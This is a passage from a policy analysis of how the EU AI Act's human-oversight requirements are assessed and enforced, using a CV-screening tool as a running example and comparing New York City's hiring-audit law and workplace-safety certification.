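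This approach works less well for human oversight than for silicone. A laboratory can identify the wrong silicone once someone has a reason to look. Failed oversight may leave few traces, because when a recruiter misses a good applicant, the result is an ordinary rejection and nobody complains. A notified body that waits for warning signs might wait a long time, so requiring at least one test of overseers before the first certificate would be safer.

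After the scandal, the EU tightened its medical device rules, and notified bodies must now audit manufacturers without notice at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act mentions only periodic audits. A maker of AI software for tumour detection may therefore get an unannounced audit under the medical device rules, but a provider of a face recognition system has no reason to expect one under the AI Act.

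### The expertise and number of notified bodies

Testing the stadium employees requires someone who can design a study involving people. The European Commission's *Article 31* requires a notified body to always have enough staff with experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI systems, data and data computing, and the requirements in Section 2. Its paragraphs on staff do not mention human factors, the study of how people work with technology.

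Because Section 2 includes Article 14, one can argue that a notified body needs someone who understands human oversight. But a lawyer who knows the article well could arguably meet that condition without having run an experiment. A notified body may also bring in an outside psychologist, as long as its own staff can judge the psychologist's work.

Member states specify what each notified body is competent to assess using the codes that the Omnibus added as Annex XIV. For the stadium system, the relevant codes would be those for remote biometric identification and for systems that process images and video. Other codes cover product laws and techniques such as generative AI. No code covers human oversight or usability, so a provider can't use the codes to find a notified body that knows how to test overseers.

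Accreditation, in which a national body confirms an assessor's competence, doesn't obviously fill this gap. Jacobs and colleagues report that Europe's accreditation bodies prefer to accredit Annex VII assessors under EN ISO/IEC 17065, a general standard for organisations that certify products, processes and services. Jacobs and colleagues consider it suitable because it lets assessors deal with both the AI system and the provider's organisation. Studying the people who oversee the system would take a third kind of expertise, which their analysis does not cover.

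The number of designated bodies is still changing, and NANDO, the Commission's public database, has the current list. The legislators postponed the rules partly because conformity assessment frameworks were being set up slowly in the member states. Notified bodies that already work under the product laws in Section A may assess AI systems if their existing designation included checks on certain points, such as independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for their products apply.

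If few notified bodies are ready in time, biometric providers could have to wait for assessment. A notified body under pressure would probably concentrate on tests it already knows how to run, and an experiment with human overseers might be one of the first things it drops.

### Borrowed procedures for regulated products

Under Article 43(3), the maker of a lift or medical device follows the assessment procedure in the law covering that product and adds the AI requirements. This is meant to avoid two separate assessments of one product. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, raise three objections.

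Their first objection concerns which systems count as high-risk. An AI system under Section A is high-risk only if the product law requires an outside assessment, and legislators wrote most of those laws without AI in mind. Custom-made medical devices are the clearest example, because most need no outside assessment even when a mistake could kill the patient. An AI system in such a device can therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, including Article 14, and the Omnibus did not change this.

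Another objection is that many product laws let the manufacturer choose a procedure designed for physical goods. In one common combination, a notified body examines a sample of the product, and the manufacturer ensures that later units match it. This works for a product such as a valve, but an AI system may change through further learning or behave in ways that nobody can predict from one inspection. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the assessor must therefore also examine how the provider's organisation deals with such changes.

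They also argue that the assessment should continue while the system is in use, because written procedures don't show whether a company follows them. This applies to human oversight too, since a radiologist may check every tumour the system highlights in the first week and hardly any after a year without mistakes.

The Omnibus addressed much of the second and third objections. The Commission's original proposal would have added an assessment of the quality management system but removed the notified body's powers to examine the data, demand tests and see the model. Jacobs and colleagues warned that an assessor could then approve a provider's organisation without testing its AI system. The final law, which appeared a week after their article, requires the assessment of the quality management system, keeps the notified body's powers and adds the surveillance in point 5 of Annex VII.

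As a result, the outside assessor of the tumour detection software has nearly the same powers as one who assesses face recognition. None of the added steps requires a test of radiologists, though a notified body familiar with usability studies might ask for one.

The Commission could weaken or simplify these duties later. By 2 August 2027 it must adopt delegated acts that specify where product laws already give equivalent protection, so that providers no longer have to meet certain AI requirements separately. It may limit Article 14, on human oversight, in this way. If it treated ordinary usability testing as equivalent to human oversight, manufacturers would have less reason to plant errors in their tests.

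The Omnibus moved machinery out of this system and into Section B, so the Commission will write the AI requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own standards for AI, a machine that meets the cited AI Act standards will be presumed to conform under the machinery law.

### EN 18286 and prEN 18285

Two of the requested standards concern the assessment itself. One of them, EN 18286, covers the provider's quality management system, which assessors now examine in some form under every Article 43 route. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" here means compliance with the provider's obligations under the AI Act, and that the standard should give notified bodies a common basis for assessing that compliance.

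After the draft failed its enquiry in January 2026, the project editor prepared answers to the 1,288 comments. According to ETUC, the committee then scheduled a five-day meeting in London in early March to consider requests to revisit those answers. The work is confidential, so outsiders cannot see which comments changed the text. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 11 June as the end of the formal approval vote and 4 August as the publication date, although Portail Qualité already listed the standard as published in July.

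Because the Commission has cited EN 18286, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity with the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers. This presumption bears only indirectly on oversight. The standard's 2025 draft has a clause on verification and validation, and it defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. If the company behind the CV-screening tool plans to train every recruiter, attendance lists may be enough to show effectiveness. If it plans for recruiters to catch 70% of the tool's errors, it has to measure how many they catch. Under this definition, the company chooses the plan that an auditor can hold it to.

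The other standard, prEN 18285, is meant to provide a framework for conformity assessment. Portail Qualité listed it as still under development in July 2026. VDE expects it to set out the phases of an assessment, the division of work between provider and assessor, and the types of evidence required for each part of the AI Act.

That list of evidence could settle much of what Annexes VI and VII leave open. For human oversight, the drafters could ask for a description of the measures, a bench test of the controls, a study with overseers, or a combination that depends on the risk. If they ask for a study whenever the provider relies on people to catch dangerous errors, an assessor can cite the standard when the file has no such study.

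## Oversight conditions that only the deployer controls

Even a careful study of overseers takes place under conditions that the provider chooses. When the provider assesses its CV-screening tool, the hospital hasn't bought it yet, so nobody can see how many applications the hospital's recruiters will handle in a day, or whether their manager will mind if they overrule the tool. Conditions at the hospital also change. It may start with four trained recruiters and have two a year later, while the provider's declaration of conformity stays the same.

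The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean* quotes its main finding that many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Oversight can vary even within one application process. In an example from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a hiring manager considers a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but another candidate is rejected because a manager clicked on a low score. An assessor who examined only the software would find the same controls in both cases.

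### How Articles 14 and 26 divide the work

Under Article 14(3), the provider builds an oversight measure into the system or specifies it for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 requires a deployer, such as a hospital, to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

An assessor can check what the provider specifies, but not whether the hospital does it:

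| Condition | What the provider could specify | What an assessor can check before the sale | What might happen at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | At most 60 applications per recruiter per day | Whether the provider tested recruiters at that pace | Two recruiters are ill and a third does 200 |
| Staffing | A second recruiter re-reads 50 rejections a week | Whether the sample is large enough | Nobody has time |
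| Training | Four hours, with a test at the end | The course and the test questions | New recruiters get a ten-minute introduction |
| Authority | Recruiters may override any score | Whether the software lets them | The manager wants a written reason for every override |
| Incentives | Overrides don't count against a recruiter | Whether the instructions include this rule | Bonuses depend on how fast recruiters fill vacancies |

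The last two rows are easy to neglect. McClune (2026) argues in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that the law requires someone who can override the system, but the systems penalise that person. The ICO had the same concern and wanted reviewers to be confident that overriding would not get them into trouble, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). An employer's paperwork may reveal little about whether reviewers are penalised for overriding. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that deployers tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight and assume it is enough.

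It is also unclear how far the provider's specification binds the hospital. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it implements the provider's measures, so the hospital could argue that a limit of 60 applications a day is a staffing decision it is free to make. The better reading is probably that the hospital may choose who reads the applications and when, but may not drop the limit, because Article 26(1) requires it to follow the instructions.

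Recital 73, which explains the purpose of Article 14, sets higher expectations for the provider. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, the provider's measures should, where appropriate, "guarantee" certain conditions, including that overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority. A software company can't guarantee the authority of another organisation's employee, but it could lock the tool until a recruiter has passed a short test. Part of the training condition would then be a built-in measure that an assessor can try out.

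The Digital Omnibus softened the general duty on AI literacy in Article 4 but did not amend Article 14 or Article 26. According to the European Parliament and Council, providers and deployers must now support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. The hospital can't rely on this softer duty for its overseers, because Article 26(2) still requires them to have the necessary competence.

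### Who is responsible for automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this division of duties fits automation bias badly. Article 14(4)(b) addresses the provider because the Act follows product safety law, which focuses on the manufacturer, but the bias occurs at the deployer. According to the research they cite, the bias is partly due to the interface and the information on it, but also to workload, complex tasks, poor training, tiredness, personality, the social environment, and whether people are accountable for the outcome. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the hospital controls much of what drives the other causes.

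Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a notification requirement and just add a paragraph on automation bias to the manual. A provider could argue that it only has to *enable* awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that defence because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and the requirement means little if nobody checks whether the measure worked. They also read a similar duty into Article 26(2), reasoning that if the legislators thought this bias important enough to name, the training and support that a deployer owes its overseers should address it too. They call this reading plausible, which seems fair, since Article 26 doesn't mention the bias.

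Even on this reading, the duty is hard to enforce because awareness is a state of mind. Courts do establish states of mind, such as intent in criminal cases, and Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that automation bias, if it occurred, could be evidence that a provider or deployer failed in its duty. But someone would have to prove that it occurred. If a recruiter accepts one wrong score, that proves little, because she might have made the same mistake without the tool. Proof requires many decisions or an expensive experiment that re-enacts the work. It is uncertain whether a standardised test will ever be good enough for court, as psychologists still argue about how well the best-known test for unconscious bias predicts behaviour. For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect cases to depend on expert witnesses, who would examine what the overseers had been told and the time stamps of their decisions.

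The expert may also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker, in which a provider considers its hiring tool fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The tool picks 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, so the ratio is 75% and the result counts as unfair. The overseer may still judge it fair, and EU non-discrimination law doesn't bind her to the provider's ratio. If she lets the result stand, an outsider can't easily tell whether she deferred to the machine or used her own judgement. This is much easier to tell when there is a known right answer, as with a misread nursing certificate.

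They make three main proposals:

- Harmonised standards should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, and cover all relevant biases. A rule about automation bias alone may push providers to make overseers too suspicious of correct outputs.
- Ideally, someone would test each oversight arrangement for the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that legislators or standards bodies want to impose that cost on every high-risk system, so a checklist verified by psychologists could be the alternative.
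- Providers and deployers should both be responsible, each for the causes they control.

A reference to the state of research would keep a standard from going out of date, but assessors would have to decide which studies count, which fits poorly with the Commission's wish for criteria that leave no room for arbitrary choices. Sharing responsibility between provider and deployer looks more achievable. The Omnibus added Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines, alongside the requirements for providers in Articles 8 to 15. The Commission could use these guidelines to specify, for instance, that the provider must test a workload limit and the deployer must keep to it.

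Laux and Ruschemeier also worried that providers could avoid Article 14. Article 6(3) lets a provider decide that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk, for example because it isn't meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. People may defer to such a system anyway. The Commission has since addressed part of this in draft guidelines, which Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) quotes as confirming that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The provider of the CV-screening tool therefore can't avoid Article 14 by arguing that a recruiter makes the final decision.

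### Evidence from the tool in use

Evidence about the hospital's recruiters starts to accumulate once they use the tool. Article 72, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets the Section 2 requirements, which include human oversight.

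Much of the useful data belongs to the deployer. Article 72 mentions data that "may be provided by deployers", and Article 26(5) requires deployers to inform the provider "where relevant", so a hospital could plausibly keep its override records to itself. A provider that wants these records should require them in the sales contract. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so if it covers only the tool's accuracy, an assessor can ask before the sale how the provider will find out if overseers stop paying attention. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans, three months before the rules apply to recruitment tools.

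The hospital must keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them. If the logs record when a recruiter opened an application and when she decided, they can expose the worst cases. Someone who rejects 40 applications in two minutes hasn't read them. Long review times are weaker evidence of careful reading, because the application may be open on the screen while the recruiter is on the phone. She could also hand the work to another AI, which might still leave normal times in the log. McClune mentions contractors who graded answers for OpenAI and lost their jobs because they had used AI to do it.

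Inspectors can look at these records and talk to the recruiters. The hospital has to cooperate with the national market surveillance authority, which can visit without notice. The Commission's AI Office may also enter premises, copy records and question staff, but its exclusive competence covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group of companies. If an AI company builds the recruitment tool on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office supervises that company and a national authority supervises the hospital. Before anybody could make the provider change the screen, the national authority would have to send the AI Office the evidence that recruiters approve everything.

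A public hospital also has to assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment describes how the deployer implements the oversight measures, and the deployer must update it when circumstances change. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a template, and the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on the draft until 15 January 2027. The assessment is another description and doesn't show how recruiters perform, but an inspector can compare the hospital's promise of two recruiters and 60 applications a day with the logs.

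### What an override rate of 1% can mean

The override rate is the easiest figure to take from the logs, and it is easy to misread. Suppose that two hospitals use the same tool, and that recruiters at both override 1% of its scores. Hospital B receives many more scanned documents, so the tool makes more mistakes there. The figures are invented:

| Per 1,000 scores | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
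| Wrong scores | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong scores that recruiters override | 9 | 8 |
| Correct scores that recruiters override | 1 | 2 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong scores that recruiters miss | 1 | 42 |

The override rate doesn't distinguish Hospital A, which has a good tool and attentive recruiters, from Hospital B, where recruiters let 42 wrong scores through. A minimum override rate would make things worse, since recruiters at Hospital A could reach it only by overriding correct scores.

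Planting errors in normal work can distinguish the two cases. Suppose each hospital adds 50 applications with wrong scores to its next 5,000 real ones. Recruiters catch 45 (90%) at Hospital A and 8 (16%) at Hospital B. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 78% to 97% and 7% to 29%, so the difference is clear.

The planted errors also help estimate how often the tool is wrong. If an expert re-reads the ten real overrides per 1,000 scores at Hospital B and finds eight justified, and recruiters there catch about 16% of errors, the tool made about 8 ÷ 0.16 = 50 errors in total. The same calculation for Hospital A gives 9 ÷ 0.90 = 10. These estimates are rough because there are so few overrides, and they assume planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones. Planting too many would also make recruiters more alert than usual.

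AESIA wants to keep planted errors out of live work because they could harm someone. For recruitment, the hospital could avoid most of that risk by inventing the applicants as well as the errors, and having the tool remove the invented applicants before anyone sends an invitation. Airports similarly sometimes add an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and tell the screener afterwards that it was a test. This would be much harder to do safely with the gas main, where a false reading could lead an operator to close a valve that should stay open.

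A nursing home that hires twice a year would need decades to collect 50 results, so the provider would have to combine results from many small customers, and a good average could hide poor results at one of them. The results also measure employees' performance. If a hospital punished recruiters for missing planted errors, they could protect themselves by overriding far more scores, including correct ones. The hospital would do better to use the results to adjust the workload or the screen.

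### Certifying oversight for stated conditions

One could argue that certifying human oversight before the sale is meaningless, because oversight happens at the hospital and the provider's declaration covers a tool that no hospital recruiter has yet used. McClune complains that nobody explains exactly how to comply with the oversight requirement or enforce it. A provider could also protect itself by specifying ideal conditions that its customers will never meet.

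But manufacturers of other products certify them for conditions they don't control. A crane comes with a load chart, which shows how much it can lift at each reach. The chart is useful even though the manufacturer can't know whether a builder will overload the crane. A provider could similarly test oversight at different workloads. It might find that recruiters catch 80% of planted errors at 60 applications a day, 65% at 120 and 45% at 200 (these figures are also invented). A hospital that expects 200 a day would then know roughly what share of errors its recruiter would catch, and could hire another recruiter or decide not to use the tool.

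This seems the stronger view, as long as the provider has tested people under the conditions it states. Without that test, "at most 60 applications a day" is only a guess, and the hospital can't tell what it loses by exceeding the limit. The conditions also have to be realistic. If employers buy the tool because they receive hundreds of applications a day, a limit of 20 a day mainly shifts the blame to them. The assessor could object that exceeding the limit is reasonably foreseeable misuse, which Article 14(2) requires oversight to address.

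Many cranes also have a device that stops them from lifting too much. The CV-screening tool could likewise count the applications each recruiter reviews and pause at the limit, or at least warn the recruiter and record that she continued. An assessor can test this in a lab, so at least part of the workload condition would no longer depend on the hospital choosing to comply.

Planted errors cannot measure whether a recruiter feels free to disagree with the tool. She may notice a planted error and leave the score alone because her manager dislikes overrides, and the log will look the same as if she had missed it. To tell the two apart, somebody has to ask her afterwards whether she saw the error, preferably someone who doesn't report to her manager.

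## The criticism that compliance produces documents without oversight

Critics of human oversight rules expect many organisations to have good records but poor oversight. A hospital can have perfect paperwork even if nobody there dares to overrule its CV-screening tool. The provider has described the override button, the hospital has kept the attendance list from the training course, and a recruiter has clicked "confirm" under every rejection. Critics think companies that show conformity through records will improve the records, because that is cheaper than making recruiters more vigilant. When the tool rejects a good nurse, the provider and the hospital can both blame the recruiter who confirmed it.

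A provider that suspects its oversight doesn't work has the strongest incentive not to test it. If the provider of a hiring tool tests recruiters and they catch only 45% of the tool's errors, that figure goes into the technical documentation, where an authority can find it. Under a clause that requires only a description of the oversight measures, the provider can skip the test, which saves money and avoids recording a bad result.

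### Green's review and later critics

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents, and discussed the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. It found that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms, although most research suggests they can't do so reliably. As a result, the policies make flawed algorithms look safe enough to use. They also shift responsibility from the people who chose the algorithm to the people who operate it.

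In one of Green's examples, Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after their face recognition system produced a false match. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline, but the people who had bought and sold the system did not have to explain why the police were using it.

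Green adds that even good oversight could do harm by making an unjust use of an algorithm easier to defend. Testing overseers cannot settle that objection, because it is about whether to use a system at all.

When Green wrote, no policy required anyone to test people and algorithms together before use. Article 9 of the final AI Act arguably requires such testing, at least where the provider relies on the overseer to reduce a risk. Whether the criticism still applies in the EU therefore depends partly on how standards writers and assessors interpret that article.

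*TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), by the technology unit of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), largely agrees with Green, though it is not an official EDPS position. It discusses 12 flawed assumptions about oversight, such as that operators know what to do and have the authority to do it. Between 2014 and 2019, for example, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups for different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, staff meant to review automated debt notices had targets that rewarded the number of notices. An assessor who read only the job descriptions would have concluded that both systems had human oversight.

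*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares vague claims about a "human in the loop" to greenwashing. It cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, adding people lowered performance. This is awkward for Article 14, since organisations often buy an AI system because it outperforms their staff. However, an operator who slightly lowers average performance may still be well worth having if they prevent one gas explosion.

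Several industry professionals in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) raised a similar worry, that overseers may have more reason to protect the business than to raise ethical concerns. The study also criticizes the Act for not specifying overseers' qualifications or independence. Article 26 requires overseers to have the "necessary" competence and authority, but it lets the deployer decide what is necessary and doesn't mention independence. Among the legal critics, Laux and Ruschemeier stay closest to the text of the Act. They warn that providers will just add a paragraph on automation bias to the manual.

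### New York City's law on hiring tools

Nobody can yet check these predictions against the AI Act, because its rules for recruitment tools don't apply until December 2027. The nearest comparison is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit on their website, and tell candidates about the tools.

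The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's selection rate is 0.8 times the men's. A US rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for audits and notices on employers' websites as if they were applying for jobs. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Consumer Reports' *New Research* counts only the 267 employers in the same study that had open jobs in the city when a student visited their website. Of these, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. On either count, about 5% had posted an audit.

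The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have posted an audit that the students didn't find. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. The law covers a tool only if its output replaces or overrules human judgement, or counts for more than any other factor. An employer whose managers play the predominant role in the decision falls outside the law, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*. An employer could therefore avoid an audit by giving managers the main role only on paper, and job applicants couldn't tell whether that role was real.

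Employers may also prefer not to know what an audit would find. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost much more.

The audits that did appear have serious gaps. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study by academics and staff of the American Civil Liberties Union, analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. It found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8, although 96% of the ratios in an earlier collection of 13 audit reports were above that level. In the example above, suppose that another 40 applicants didn't state their sex and that 10 of them advanced. If all 40 were women, the ratio would be 0.71 instead of 0.8.

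The audits may also omit human oversight. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole decision process. An employer could publish a flawless audit of the tool's scores without anyone checking how its recruiters use them.

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department responsible reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most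 of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include interviews and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that the law led some employers to stop using the tools even though nobody was enforcing it. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, since no law requires employers to publish the biases of their human recruiters.

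The New York law differs from the AI Act in several ways:

| | New York City | AI Act, for a recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duty | The employer | The provider, with some duties for the employer |
| Who does the assessment | An independent auditor | The provider itself |
| Can human involvement take the tool outside the rules? | Yes, if people play the predominant role | No, according to the Commission's draft guidelines |
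| What the public can see | A summary of the audit | An entry in the EU database, but not the technical documentation |
| How authorities find problems | Mainly through complaints | Complaints, inspections and access to documentation |

The low number of published audits is a poor guide to the EU, where a provider must register its tool and attach the CE marking before selling it, and so can't easily avoid notice. The Comptroller's findings are much more relevant. City officials apparently missed most of the problems even though the documents they reviewed were short and consisted largely of tables of ratios. An EU authority would have to judge whether recruiters can oversee a tool effectively from a far longer file, which the provider would have written without an outside auditor.

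### Certified management systems and workplace injuries

Process requirements seem to have worked better in workplace safety. OHSAS 18001, the health and safety management standard that formed the basis for ISO 45001, required certified employers to have certain procedures in place, but not to reach a particular injury rate. This makes it a good test of whether process requirements change results.

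Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official US injury data. They matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. If injuries fell by three a year at certified workplaces and by one at the others, the estimated effect of certification would be two fewer injuries a year. They estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%. Certified workplaces had also been safer to begin with, so a simple comparison of the two groups would have overstated the effect of certification.

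A Spanish study found much less. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, used a survey of 5,147 firms, of which 1,898 had the certificate:

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant, and certified firms did worse. But certification was more common in dangerous industries, and the survey compared firms at one point in time, so it couldn't separate the effect of certification from the danger of the work. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues also cite research suggesting that some firms adopt such standards mainly to look respectable.

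The US study has the stronger design, and it is good evidence against the claim that process rules produce only paperwork. But the employers it studied chose to get certified, and an outside body checked their procedures. The company behind the CV-screening tool has to comply whether it cares or not, and it assesses itself. Injuries are also easier to notice than oversight failures. A factory manager knows when a worker breaks an arm, but a hospital may never learn that it missed a good nurse, so it gets little feedback for improving its procedures.

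The certificates covered organisations, whereas Article 14 applies to products. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction for ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management system standard, and warns that certification under it does not amount to compliance with the AI Act. The injury studies are therefore most relevant to EN 18286, the standard for the provider's quality management system. They give some reason to expect that providers who follow it will, on average, build better systems, but even an average improvement of 20% wouldn't show whether recruiters can oversee a particular tool.

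### How well the replies hold up

Records are useful beyond the assessment because an authority can use them after an accident or a complaint to trace what happened and who was responsible. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the EU's Court of Justice rarely investigates facts itself and relies heavily on what the parties submit, so a case about automation bias could depend on the surviving records.

The kind of record matters, however. A signed form saying that the recruiter took a course on automation bias mainly helps the provider and the hospital blame her. A log showing that she had 200 applications to check that day puts some of the responsibility on the hospital. A report on how many errors recruiters miss at that pace shows whether the provider should have warned the hospital. The EDPS's technology unit similarly wants investigators to ask why the system overloaded its operator with alerts,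 instead of why the operator didn't step in.

Injured people also need access to the records. Wilson and colleagues note that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which citizens' groups had already criticised for putting trade secrets ahead of claimants' interests.

Another reply is that high-risk systems are too varied for one threshold. Laux and Ruschemeier partly agree, because measures that legislators or standards bodies prescribe in advance for every use could miss what matters in a particular one. The *TechDispatch* also rejects a single model of oversight, yet it calls for standard metrics to assess how well oversight works. These positions are compatible, because variety is a good argument against a common pass mark but not against compulsory measurement. Medical device makers already have to test with users, although no single pass rate applies to all devices.

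The cost to small companies is a more serious problem. The earlier test of the CV-screening tool took about 19 hours of recruiters' time. At an assumed €50 an hour, that time costs less than €1,000, but having a specialist design the study costs much more. A small company could probably afford this once, but it would struggle if it needed radiologists instead of recruiters, if its system rarely made mistakes, or if it had to repeat the study after every update.

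Green suggests a cheaper sequence, in which developers test the system first on members of the public online and then on practitioners in a lab. The online test can reveal a confusing screen before anyone pays for a radiologist's time. Cost is a good reason to limit how often providers must run such tests, but a weak reason to let them claim without evidence that their overseers keep a serious risk under control, since the people affected by the system would then be harmed by its errors.

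Finally, a provider can game a fixed pass mark, as New York's audits show. Suppose a vendor pools the results from two employers. At one, the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.6. At the other, it selects 50 of 100 in each group. The pooled figures are 100 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the published ratio is exactly 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues list opaque pooling among the audits' problems. They also describe the risk of "discrimination-hacking", where an auditor picks the data or the model with the best-looking result.

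A provider could also game an oversight test by planting obvious errors or training recruiters to reject almost everything. But descriptions are even easier to game, because the provider doesn't have to reach any result. A standard could make cheating on the test harder by limiting false alarms and having somebody outside the company choose the planted errors. Even an imperfect pass mark would then probably reveal more than a description of the override button.

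### Proposed remedies

Critics have proposed several ways to produce evidence of oversight, and they differ in who does the work and when:

| Proposal | Source | What it would mean for the CV-screening tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments before use, then public approval | Green, for government bodies | A public hospital shows that its recruiters improve the tool's decisions, and an accountable body can refuse | Slow, and hard to apply to private employers |
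| A checklist that psychologists have verified | Laux and Ruschemeier, where testing costs too much | The provider checks the screen and training against known causes of automation bias | Recruiters may still miss the errors |
| Regular external audits | *TechDispatch* | An auditor examines how much recruiters rely on the tool and whether they have time to disagree | Comes after the hospital has started using it |
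| Published results of oversight tests | *TechDispatch*, following Laux | The hospital can compare tools before buying one | Providers may choose easy tests |
| A central archive with standard formats | Gerchick and colleagues | Researchers can compare results across providers and years | Doesn't improve a bad test |

Green's proposal is the most demanding, and the only one in the table that puts the decision to use a system to a public vote or review. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must publish a report on the proposed use, and the city council discusses it in public before approving or rejecting it. A public hospital in the EU already has to assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses the tool, so it could add evidence about its recruiters to that assessment. It is less clear who would approve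 a private employer's use of the tool.

Requiring tests with people only for the highest risks would spare many small companies from running them. But every system covered by Article 14 is already "high-risk", so the standard would need another criterion, such as how much the provider relies on the overseer to limit the risk. For example, if a relief valve alone keeps a gas main safe, the provider could skip testing how operators react.

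Some design changes might be worth requiring even without testing each product. Green reports that people can use an algorithm better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. The CV-screening tool could hide each score until the recruiter has recorded her own view, and an assessor could check this in a minute. The hospital would save less time than it hoped, which is probably why few providers would do this voluntarily.

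Publication would be fairly cheap, but New York's experience shows that the format matters. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the audits, partly because employers put them in different places and formats. Some posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which then disappeared. The EU could avoid this by adding a few compulsory fields to its existing database of high-risk systems:

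- how many people took part in the test, and what jobs they have
- how many cases they handled, and how quickly
- the share of the system's errors they caught
- the share of correct outputs they rejected
- who chose the errors, and which version of the system they tested

Because providers must register their systems anyway, an empty field in the registration would be visible. In New York, by contrast, nobody can tell whether an employer without a published audit has ignored the law or doesn't use a tool the law covers.

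Published results would also help committees set thresholds for particular sectors. At present, a committee that required recruiters to catch 70% of a tool's errors would mostly be guessing. With comparable results from 30 recruitment tools, it could see whether recruiters reach 70% easily or not at all, and what the better tools do differently. Hospitals could set their own minimum when they invite providers to bid, without waiting for a committee.
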